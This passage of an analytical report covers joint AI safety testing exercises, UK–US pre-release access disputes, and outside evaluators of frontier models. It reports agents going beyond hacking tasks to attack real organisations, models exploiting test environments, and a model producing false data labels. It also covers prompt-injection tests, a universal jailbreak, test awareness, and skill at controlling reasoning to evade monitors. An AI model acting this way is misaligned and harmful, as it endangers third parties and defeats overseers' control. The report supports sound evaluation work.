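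The members published no scores from this strand in their summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In the pilot, each team had made its own choices and the teams had reconciled them afterwards. The members reported that the review was faster this time because they agreed on the prompts before testing and used one software framework, the British institute's Inspect.

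Sharing a set-up saves work, but comparing scores is then unlikely to reveal a fault in it. The pilot exposed Singapore's parsing problem because the other two teams had written different code.

### AI agents in July 2025

The third exercise was the largest. All nine members other than the United States took part, although one strand used software that CAISI had written for running Cybench. The published accounts include no reason for the US absence.

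The exercise tested agents, which can do harm through their actions as well as their words. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the strand on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader, but Seah and colleagues credit Japan only with translation, annotation and checking.

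#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore tested two models as agents in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open-weight. Each attempted 156 tasks per language with simulated tools, such as email or banking functions, that could do no real damage.

The tasks came in three types, each with its own standard for safe behaviour:

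- **Malicious requests.** The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- **Hidden instructions.** The user asked for something ordinary, but a file or web page contained an instruction to steal data or money. The agent passed if it did not carry out the hidden instruction. It failed if it refused the user's ordinary request.
- **Risky or unclear requests.** The user meant no harm, but the agent could cause some by accident, for example by posting a list of messages that included a password. The agent passed if it completed the task safely or asked for clarification.

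People at the institutes reviewed every step the agent took. Two other models, C and D, judged the same records. Seah and colleagues then calculated two figures:

- Pass rate = tasks that humans marked as a pass ÷ all tasks
- Discrepancy rate = tasks on which the human and the judge model disagreed about pass or fail ÷ all tasks that the human was able to mark

Model A's pass rate averaged about 46%, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B's averaged about 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%. The judge models disagreed with humans more often than in the previous exercise. Model C's discrepancy rate ranged from 15% to 36% and Model D's from 23% to 41%, with averages of about 23% and 28% according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In one case the agent was asked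 to move money from stolen accounts, and the judge models treated the request as harmless.

These pass rates are much lower than the acceptability rates of February 2025, but the models, risks and scoring had all changed. The pass rate also combines safety with competence, since an agent failed if it could not complete a harmless task because it could not operate a tool. Such breakdowns affected about 30% of these tasks in English.

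Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's team found that Model B's pass rate on the information-leak tasks was about eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The team thought the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. The French team concluded that evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each type of task.

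Translation was harder than in the previous exercise because the tools were computer code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Some tasks also needed new local details. Some of the ten fraud tasks Kenya had written mentioned the mobile payment service M-Pesa, which Singapore replaced with Airtel Money in the Hindi version.

Several members added their own experiments. France tried another model and a different prompt for the judge. South Korea ran Model A at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer.

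#### Hacking tests from a common baseline

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 tasks of Intercode. In each task, an agent has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Australia drew on outside researchers, including CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence.

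The members began from a common baseline. Each model had ten attempts at every task, a temperature of 0.7, two main tools for running commands and code, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each member then varied different settings while keeping the rest fixed.

One full pass through both benchmarks took 2,380 attempts (119 tasks, ten attempts each, two models). The members tried four other temperatures, a larger token budget, two other prompts and removing either tool. Those nine variations come to about 21,000 attempts. If all three members had run every variation, they would have needed about 64,000.

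Because each variation changed only one setting from the common baseline, the members could attribute a change in the score to that setting. They could not do this in the pilot's SQuAD2.0 test, because the teams' prompts differed in several ways at once. A variation run by only one member had no independent check. The members reduced this risk by sharing software and by having colleagues from Kenya, Canada and South Korea help analyse the records.

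The members combined the results using HiBayES, a statistical framework from the British institute. They estimated the chance of success on each task from the number of successful attempts, grouped the tasks by benchmark, and calculated how much each setting raised or lowered that chance. They also allowed the effect of temperature to differ between the two models.

| What varied | Effect on success |
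|---|---|
| Benchmark | Largest effect; Cybench was much harder than Intercode |
| Temperature | Higher values reduced Model E's success but had little effect on Model F |
| Token budget | Almost no gain from doubling 2.5 million to 5 million |
| Prompt | No significant effect |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect, because the models usually found a way round it |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off |

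According to the report's closing list of findings, which UK AISI's summary repeats, Model F got worse at higher temperatures. The detailed results consistently show this for Model E instead, so the labels in the list are probably swapped. Seah and colleagues suggest that two other settings, which limited the randomness of Model F's output, may have protected it from the effect of temperature.

The result on token budgets shows why evaluators need to read the records as well as count successes. Model E gained almost nothing from a larger budget, even though it ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. The records showed that Model E often repeated itself, while Model F more often gave up. In 55% of its attempts, Model E restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next, and in 29% it repeated an identical action at least three times in a row.

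Seah and colleagues warn that this finding may not apply to stronger models. At a temperature of 1.0, Models E and F succeeded in only about 10% and 8% of Cybench attempts, whereas the best models of late 2026 can break into an entire simulated company network. In other work, the British institute has found that larger token budgets raise success rates in hacking tasks. The lasting advice is to find the point where extra tokens stop helping a comparable model and set the limit beyond it.

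The number of attempts also affected the results. Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model F did so on 45. With a single attempt, the result on about half the tasks would have been partly luck. The fraud and leaks strand used a single run for each model and language, so its small differences between languages mean little. Seah and colleagues point out that a two-point difference in pass rate amounted to about three tasks.

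The records also showed faults in the tests. One Intercode task gave the agent the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. More capable agents might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understated what the models could do.

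### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In all three exercises, the members divided the work without anyone having permanent authority to assign it. Members led individual strands, and those roles ended with the exercise. A strand leader did some of what a permanent lead would do. Singapore, for instance, supplied the testing platform, wrote the annotation guide and led the analysis, and the other members accepted this for one project.

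*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how these arrangements distributed control and distinguishes two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. It includes both setting an evaluation's rules and the lesser power of adding tasks or languages under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation depends on.

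The study, published in November 2026, covers 29 roles: ten institutes in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third. Three researchers coded the roles from published reports and settled disagreements by discussion. Singapore and the UK have a documented role in all three exercises, and every other institute has one in two. The totals count the exercises in which each institute did a given kind of work:

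| Institute | Led | Led or added to the design | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise or a strand also ran models in it. Among the others, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran models at least once, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed, the opposite of Kenya's role.

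Kenya's part in the design grew. In February 2025 its staff annotated and analysed Kiswahili responses. By July they were also writing tasks about fraud and impersonation, and they helped analyse the hacking records. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues class this as "extractive collaboration", their term for an arrangement in which a participant contributes work while others control the infrastructure and most of the design.

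That label sounds like an accusation, which the evidence does not support. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role or took it because it lacked the resources for another. Canada is rich and its role was close to Kenya's, so national income alone does not explain the division of roles. Both may have agreed to specialise in languages because Singapore already had a working platform. The reports may also leave out some of what the participants did.

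There is a good practical case for having one institute run the models, since ten institutes would waste effort if each built its own system to run the same prompts. But an institute that only annotates another's output may be unable to repeat the test when a new model appears. Kenya's staff could identify a Kiswahili problem that nobody else was looking for, but the published records do not show that they could have tested for it on their own. Adan and colleagues want participants to have direct access to the models and to lead a strand of their own.

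In the agent exercise, the judge models were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of risk. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, is not a member of the Network, while Kenya, where Kiswahili is spoken, had no documented part in running the models. Adan and colleagues argue that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools, though they do not claim that this caused the errors.

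The earlier results make the connection between control and errors look weaker. In February 2025 the judge model disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. In July, Singapore itself analysed the Hindi results. A shortage of training data in some of these languages may explain more of the errors than the distribution of control does. Either way, evaluators need to check a judge model separately in each language.

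### After the third exercise

Some of the lessons reached *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guidance that the Network, now called NAAIMES for short, published in July 2026. The members advise evaluators to check a judge model against human judgements on a representative sample, and to consider using several judges and measuring how often they agree. They also endorse preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start work with the model. The pilot teams had discussed preregistration after their scores diverged. The guidance excludes agents, so it omits much of what the members learned in the third exercise about translating tools and judging an agent's steps.

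The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues had found none by October 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute mentions no new joint test in its account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. After three exercises in nine months, the members seem to have moved from joint testing to writing about how to test.

Two of the institutes, South Korea's and Singapore's, did continue. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported in January 2026 that they had completed a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data during routine work. The institutes found that agents could leak information even when nobody was trying to make them. Both had worked on the same problem in the third exercise, where Singapore led that strand and South Korea ran its own variations.

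## British and American testing of unreleased models

Testing a closed model before launch needs the developer's consent, unlike most of the work in the joint exercises. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test such models together, and leading American developers gave the British institute early access to many of them over the next two years. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them.

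### The 2024 agreement and the joint tests

The British institute was already testing models before release when it signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. AISI lists the agreement's aims as testing advanced models jointly, sharing research, sharing access to models and exchanging expert staff. Sharing access was the hardest to promise because it depended on the developers as well as the two governments.

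The British and American institutes published the results of two joint pre-release tests in 2024. They reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The tests covered hacking, biology, reasoning and coding, and testers also tried to get round the Anthropic model's safeguards.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* summarises the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research, engineering and reasoning, but testers found several ways to make it give dangerous answers. Sonnet and o1 posed similar hacking risks, although o1 had problems with reliability and tool use. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* adds that, with specialist software, Sonnet matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Newer models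 have long since surpassed both, so these findings are now of historical interest.

Two institutes can test the same model and get different results, as the teams in the Network's pilot found that autumn. Those teams could take their time comparing their work because the model was already public. Teams testing a model before its launch have much less time to find out why they disagree.

Joint testing suited the institutes because they wanted to test the same models. AISI said in October 2024 that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. An American institute with the same aim would choose nearly the same models. By working together, the two could at least plan their tests around each other's.

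The British institute lists no joint pre-release test among its publications after o1. It next assessed a single model jointly with the Americans in July 2026. That model, Kimi K3, is Chinese, so the institutes did not need an American developer's cooperation. They may have continued to share findings privately on American models, but most of their public work from 2025 onwards has been separate.

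### Access by consent

UK AISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with individual developers. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-release testing compulsory. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that the institute tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, and had tested more than 30 since November 2023.

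These arrangements grew during 2025. In September, UK AISI described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security. In November, it published tests of whether Anthropic's models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, pursued goals Anthropic had not intended. In December, it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to submit models to both CAISI and UK AISI before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft planned to work with CAISI to improve methods for provoking unexpected behaviour and finding routes to misuse, and to build shared datasets and workflows. It also planned research with UK AISI on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations.

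Microsoft said it took part because the institutes and the agencies they work with have national-security expertise that a company lacks. Besides getting early access to models, UK AISI can switch off the filters that developers use to block misuse, which ordinary customers cannot do. If it lost an agreement, it could still test a developer's model once the model went on sale, but the results would reflect the filters as well as the model.

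Each of the five developers deals separately with each of the two institutes, which makes ten relationships. A developer can give a model to one institute but not the other, or submit one model and withhold the next. The published accounts of the May agreements leave unclear which institute should test a model first.

### The export order of June 2026

A month later the US government showed that it could override a developer's choice. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI. The Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, relaying a Financial Times report in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, says that officials acted after discovering a way round the models' safeguards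 and that the ban extended to foreign staff at American AI companies. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks.

On or shortly before 26 June, the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions it trusted (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026).

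The British institute had already seen both models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was also running Mythos 5 in late July, so the export order either did not affect British testing or interrupted it only briefly. Even so, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

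### The incident at UK AISI and the testing pause

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Some of the AI agents being tested had gone beyond their task and taken harmful or potentially harmful actions targeting real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

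The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find the limits of what the models could do. It said this trade-off had been acceptable with weaker models, but acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the approach. Its staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

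UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened its controls. It planned narrower internet access, monitoring that could block an agent during a run, and checks that each task had a legitimate solution. It also planned an independent review by METR.

Developers had similar problems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had exploited weaknesses in an internal test environment, according to the Indian Express. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found three in which models had reached the internet from the test environments of outside contractors and broken into real organisations' systems. It paused those evaluations too. Several of the bodies best able to test models' hacking abilities were therefore repairing their test environments at the same time.

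### September and October 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than an ordinary product, and Anthropic supplied it only to approved American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as soon as possible. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

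**7–9 September.** In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting about AI and the workforce. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the Mythos 5.1 report. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham spoke about AI and national security in general terms, while the Cabinet Office pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra.

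De Zoete addressed the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to Parliament that month. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that de Zoete added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. He argued that it could test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", which implies that it did not need every release.

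On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

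On 1 October, UK AISI published an account of its security changes and the work still to do. It resumed most of its testing around the same time.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

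Narayan's announcement is limited evidence of a full return, because the reports of the White House request had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, and the minister did not list the other models being tested. Better evidence for OpenAI came on 1 December, when UK AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off. Neither announcement established whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

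### Each government's reasons

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that prior US review had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security reason has some force. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional body that holds the model could lose control of it. CNA places the request amid a series of incidents in which AI systems entered real computer systems without permission. In one, which Australian officials had disclosed the day before, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. UK AISI's own incident showed that even a well-funded tester could let an agent act on the outside world, although it was not among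 the official's reported reasons.

But the reason fits some models better than others. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to a limited group, so having one fewer recipient did reduce the risk of a leak. It is harder to see what the United States gained by withholding a model from an allied government when the developer was about to sell it widely. A short delay would make sense if American agencies were using the time to repair their systems, but the administration did not publish a timetable.

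The claim of a consistent policy is also hard to check. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release. American officials may have reviewed each model first, in which case the policy existed but had not previously kept the British out. Or the administration may not have applied the policy strictly until September.

It is also unclear whether the request explains the loss of Mythos 5.1. LBC says it does. The Financial Times reports that some British officials suspected it did but had no confirmation. Anthropic said it was coordinating access with the US government, which supports the suspicion because it shows that the government had some part in deciding who received the model. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report.

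The British government avoided a public quarrel, saying that it was working closely with the US government and the developers and that no country could tackle cross-border risks alone. Privately, officials worried about national security and the economic cost of falling behind. Narayan was more direct once access had returned. The Indian Express quotes the minister as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

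### The tests that did not happen

The status of the main American releases in this period was as follows:

| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | By mid-June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, to approved US organisations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly withheld; Anthropic did not confirm |
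| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly withheld; OpenAI did not confirm |

The clearest loss was the missing British test of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic described it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two subjects on which government evaluators can use secret information. It also succeeded the model that took most of the unsanctioned actions in July. UK AISI had found that problem, but when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 five weeks later, the institute could not check whether the company had fixed it.

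De Zoete's argument that a selection of models is enough works better for capability than for behaviour. If GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 had similar hacking skills, the government could learn from testing one of them roughly what attackers might soon be able to do, but it would learn much less about whether the other model would exceed its instructions. In the July tests, Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in 35. Most of those actions belonged to one connected sequence, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but they don't support treating the models as interchangeable.

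An older model from the same developer is not a safe substitute for a new one either. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Washington was not responsible for all of the missing tests. During its own pause, the institute would probably not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had supplied the model. It could still have tested the model's biology skills or safeguards, or used simulations with no internet access, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. The pause and the lack of access overlapped for most of September, so the public record cannot show how many tests each prevented.

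#### Possible substitutes

American bodies were the most obvious replacements for UK AISI, since the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to similar US organisations. CAISI could work with American security agencies and had a stronger claim than UK AISI to the developers' cooperation, but it had far less money. Even if CAISI tested the model thoroughly, British officials would have to rely on whatever the US government chose to share.

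Agencies elsewhere in Europe had less access than UK AISI. When Anthropic restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, UK AISI tested it and published the results within about a week of the announcement. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies whose officials Politico contacted, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the German agency had received information about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The European Commission would not say whether its AI Office had access. Other members of UK AISI's network did not get the same access to a developer by belonging to it.

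Private evaluators with their own contracts could have run some of the tests, but not those that need secret information. Anthropic could test its own model, but it had paused some of its cyber evaluations a month earlier, and nobody outside the company could treat its result as an independent check. A British government trying to protect British systems therefore had no full replacement for UK AISI's testing, and would have had none even if an American agency had run every test UK AISI had planned.

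### Who decided the order of testing

The developers had formal control, because their agreements were voluntary and the White House had made a request, not an order, but refusing would have been risky. *ΗΠΑ*, the Greek outlet enikos.gr's account of Politico's report, describes a choice between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and angering the White House. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about angering the White House, since the same administration had used export controls against it in June.

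The request also came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose main job is not testing models. CAISI and UK AISI had published a joint assessment only two months earlier, but their good working relationship could not protect either institute from a decision made above them. Britain's role as the Network's coordinator gave it no power to object, and a minister reportedly lobbied another government instead.

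The United States acted like a lead in trying to decide the order in which evaluators worked, but it did not publicly assign the postponed British tests to anyone else or promise to share its own results. A recognised lead that put one evaluator last would have to consider what that evaluator had planned to test, but the White House had no such responsibility to the British.

The order of testing matters because evaluators have so little time with a model before launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model three weeks before its planned release. If an American review must come first and takes two weeks, the British have one week left. If the review takes all three weeks, the British have no time to test before launch, even though nobody has formally refused them access. The developer could delay the launch, but commercial pressure discourages that.

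If the institutes tested at the same time, as they did in 2024, neither would have to wait and each could catch the other's errors. This would not satisfy a government that wants to repair its own systems before any foreign body holds the model. A fixed time limit on the first review would be a compromise, since American agencies would still go first and British evaluators would know when they could begin. Reports of the October reversal describe no such limit, so the two governments appear to have restored access without settling how long a future review could delay it.

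### November and December 2026

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he was opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries. He also offered developers independent evaluation of their models. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, UK AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier testing, AI-based cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not say how much would go to testing.

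Burnham's case rested partly on a new letter from the institute. The letter warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wants the G20 to agree in 2027 that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage such risks. Until a government with jurisdiction over the developers requires them to allow such checks, UK AISI will still need their consent, and the US government's tolerance, to test the next American model before release.

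## Private evaluators and the developers who choose them

Private evaluators depend on developers even more than UK AISI does. They have no government backing, and some take payment or free use of a model from the company they are testing.

### How a developer arranges outside tests

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, its members base the timing and depth of outside testing on the model, the planned release, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. A model near one of the danger thresholds its developer has set may need several kinds of outside test, while a limited check may be enough for a model far below it.

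OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that the company gives to outsiders. In one, outsiders run their own tests, which for GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In another, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and answer a survey. Biologists did this for GPT-5, rating how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

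The third group reviews the company's methods without repeating its tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that training, so OpenAI showed reviewers its records and asked for criticism over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This avoided the expense of repeating the work, but as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

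How much an outside test can find depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the work can take. They combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
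|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs only | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full internals, with the option of further training | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

They link the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. They also count a model's written reasoning as part of AL1, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat it as grey-box access, so two reports can describe the same access differently.

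The time evaluators get varies just as much. Some outside evaluations last more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short evaluation leaves little time to fix a broken test or build one for the model being evaluated.

The developer can also limit what outside evaluators publish. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work product. One excerpt exempts results from a version already on general sale. An evaluator with those terms could repeat its test after launch and publish freely, but too late to affect the decision to release.

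METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without safeguards, as well as the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The safety report that accompanies the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), shows how one developer divided up the work. It reports tests by three outside evaluators in its sections on robustness, alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (how easily a second system can notice when the model does not).

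| Evaluator | Subject | Access or conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that redirect an agent | Version with safeguards on | Estimated attack success of 8.5% over 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| UK AISI | Acting outside the assigned task; sabotage of safety research | Simulated systems; raw reasoning visible | Attacks on outside software projects, but no sabotage of research |
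| UK AISI | Abilities that could help a model evade monitoring | Limited time; no completed tests of agents | Much greater control over its own written reasoning |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The most useful overlap was between UK AISI and OpenAI itself. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. UK AISI tested for similar behavior by simulating a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in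 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. With a more explicit ban, it still did so in 2 of 500.

UK AISI's result added a great deal to OpenAI's, which on its own might have suggested that the problem was gone. It did so because UK AISI designed its own scenario from recent real incidents, whereas rerunning OpenAI's puzzles would probably have produced another zero. OpenAI cautioned that its test involved just two planted targets, and UK AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which may have influenced its behaviour.

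OpenAI and UK AISI also measured how well Astra could control its written reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words. A model with this skill could hide its intentions from a monitor that reads the reasoning. UK AISI found that Astra complied in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures for reasoning of medium length were 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. The two organizations used different tests, but both found a large increase.

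The biggest omission in this part of the card is that UK AISI did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent on a long task. UK AISI also made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI ran such tests and found that Astra, when told to hide sabotage, sometimes avoided triggering the company's most urgent alert. The monitorability section includes no outside check on that finding, although OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of its safeguards for the launch.

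Apollo did not regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo also had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

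*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security evaluator Irregular, reports that the model had complete success in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% success in evading detection. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra broke into a hardened network in UK AISI's Zero Energy test, but the targets differed and no human defenders were watching, so the two findings can both be correct. A government with only one of these findings would know less about what the model could do.

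Developers sometimes run outside evaluators' tests themselves. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, as one sign of whether the model could help with dangerous laboratory work. OpenAI controlled the settings and the scoring. Astra scored 55.8%, well above the 31% that OpenAI uses as its estimate of strong expert performance.

These assignments are fairly stable. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reported UK AISI's work on alignment and monitorability, and Apollo's on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). Repeat work lets an evaluator compare one model with the next and improve its methods. Stable assignments can also leave a subject without an evaluator for several releases.

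A developer can also change its product after outside evaluators have finished testing. In six hours of expert effort, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that defeated the model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration.

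### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

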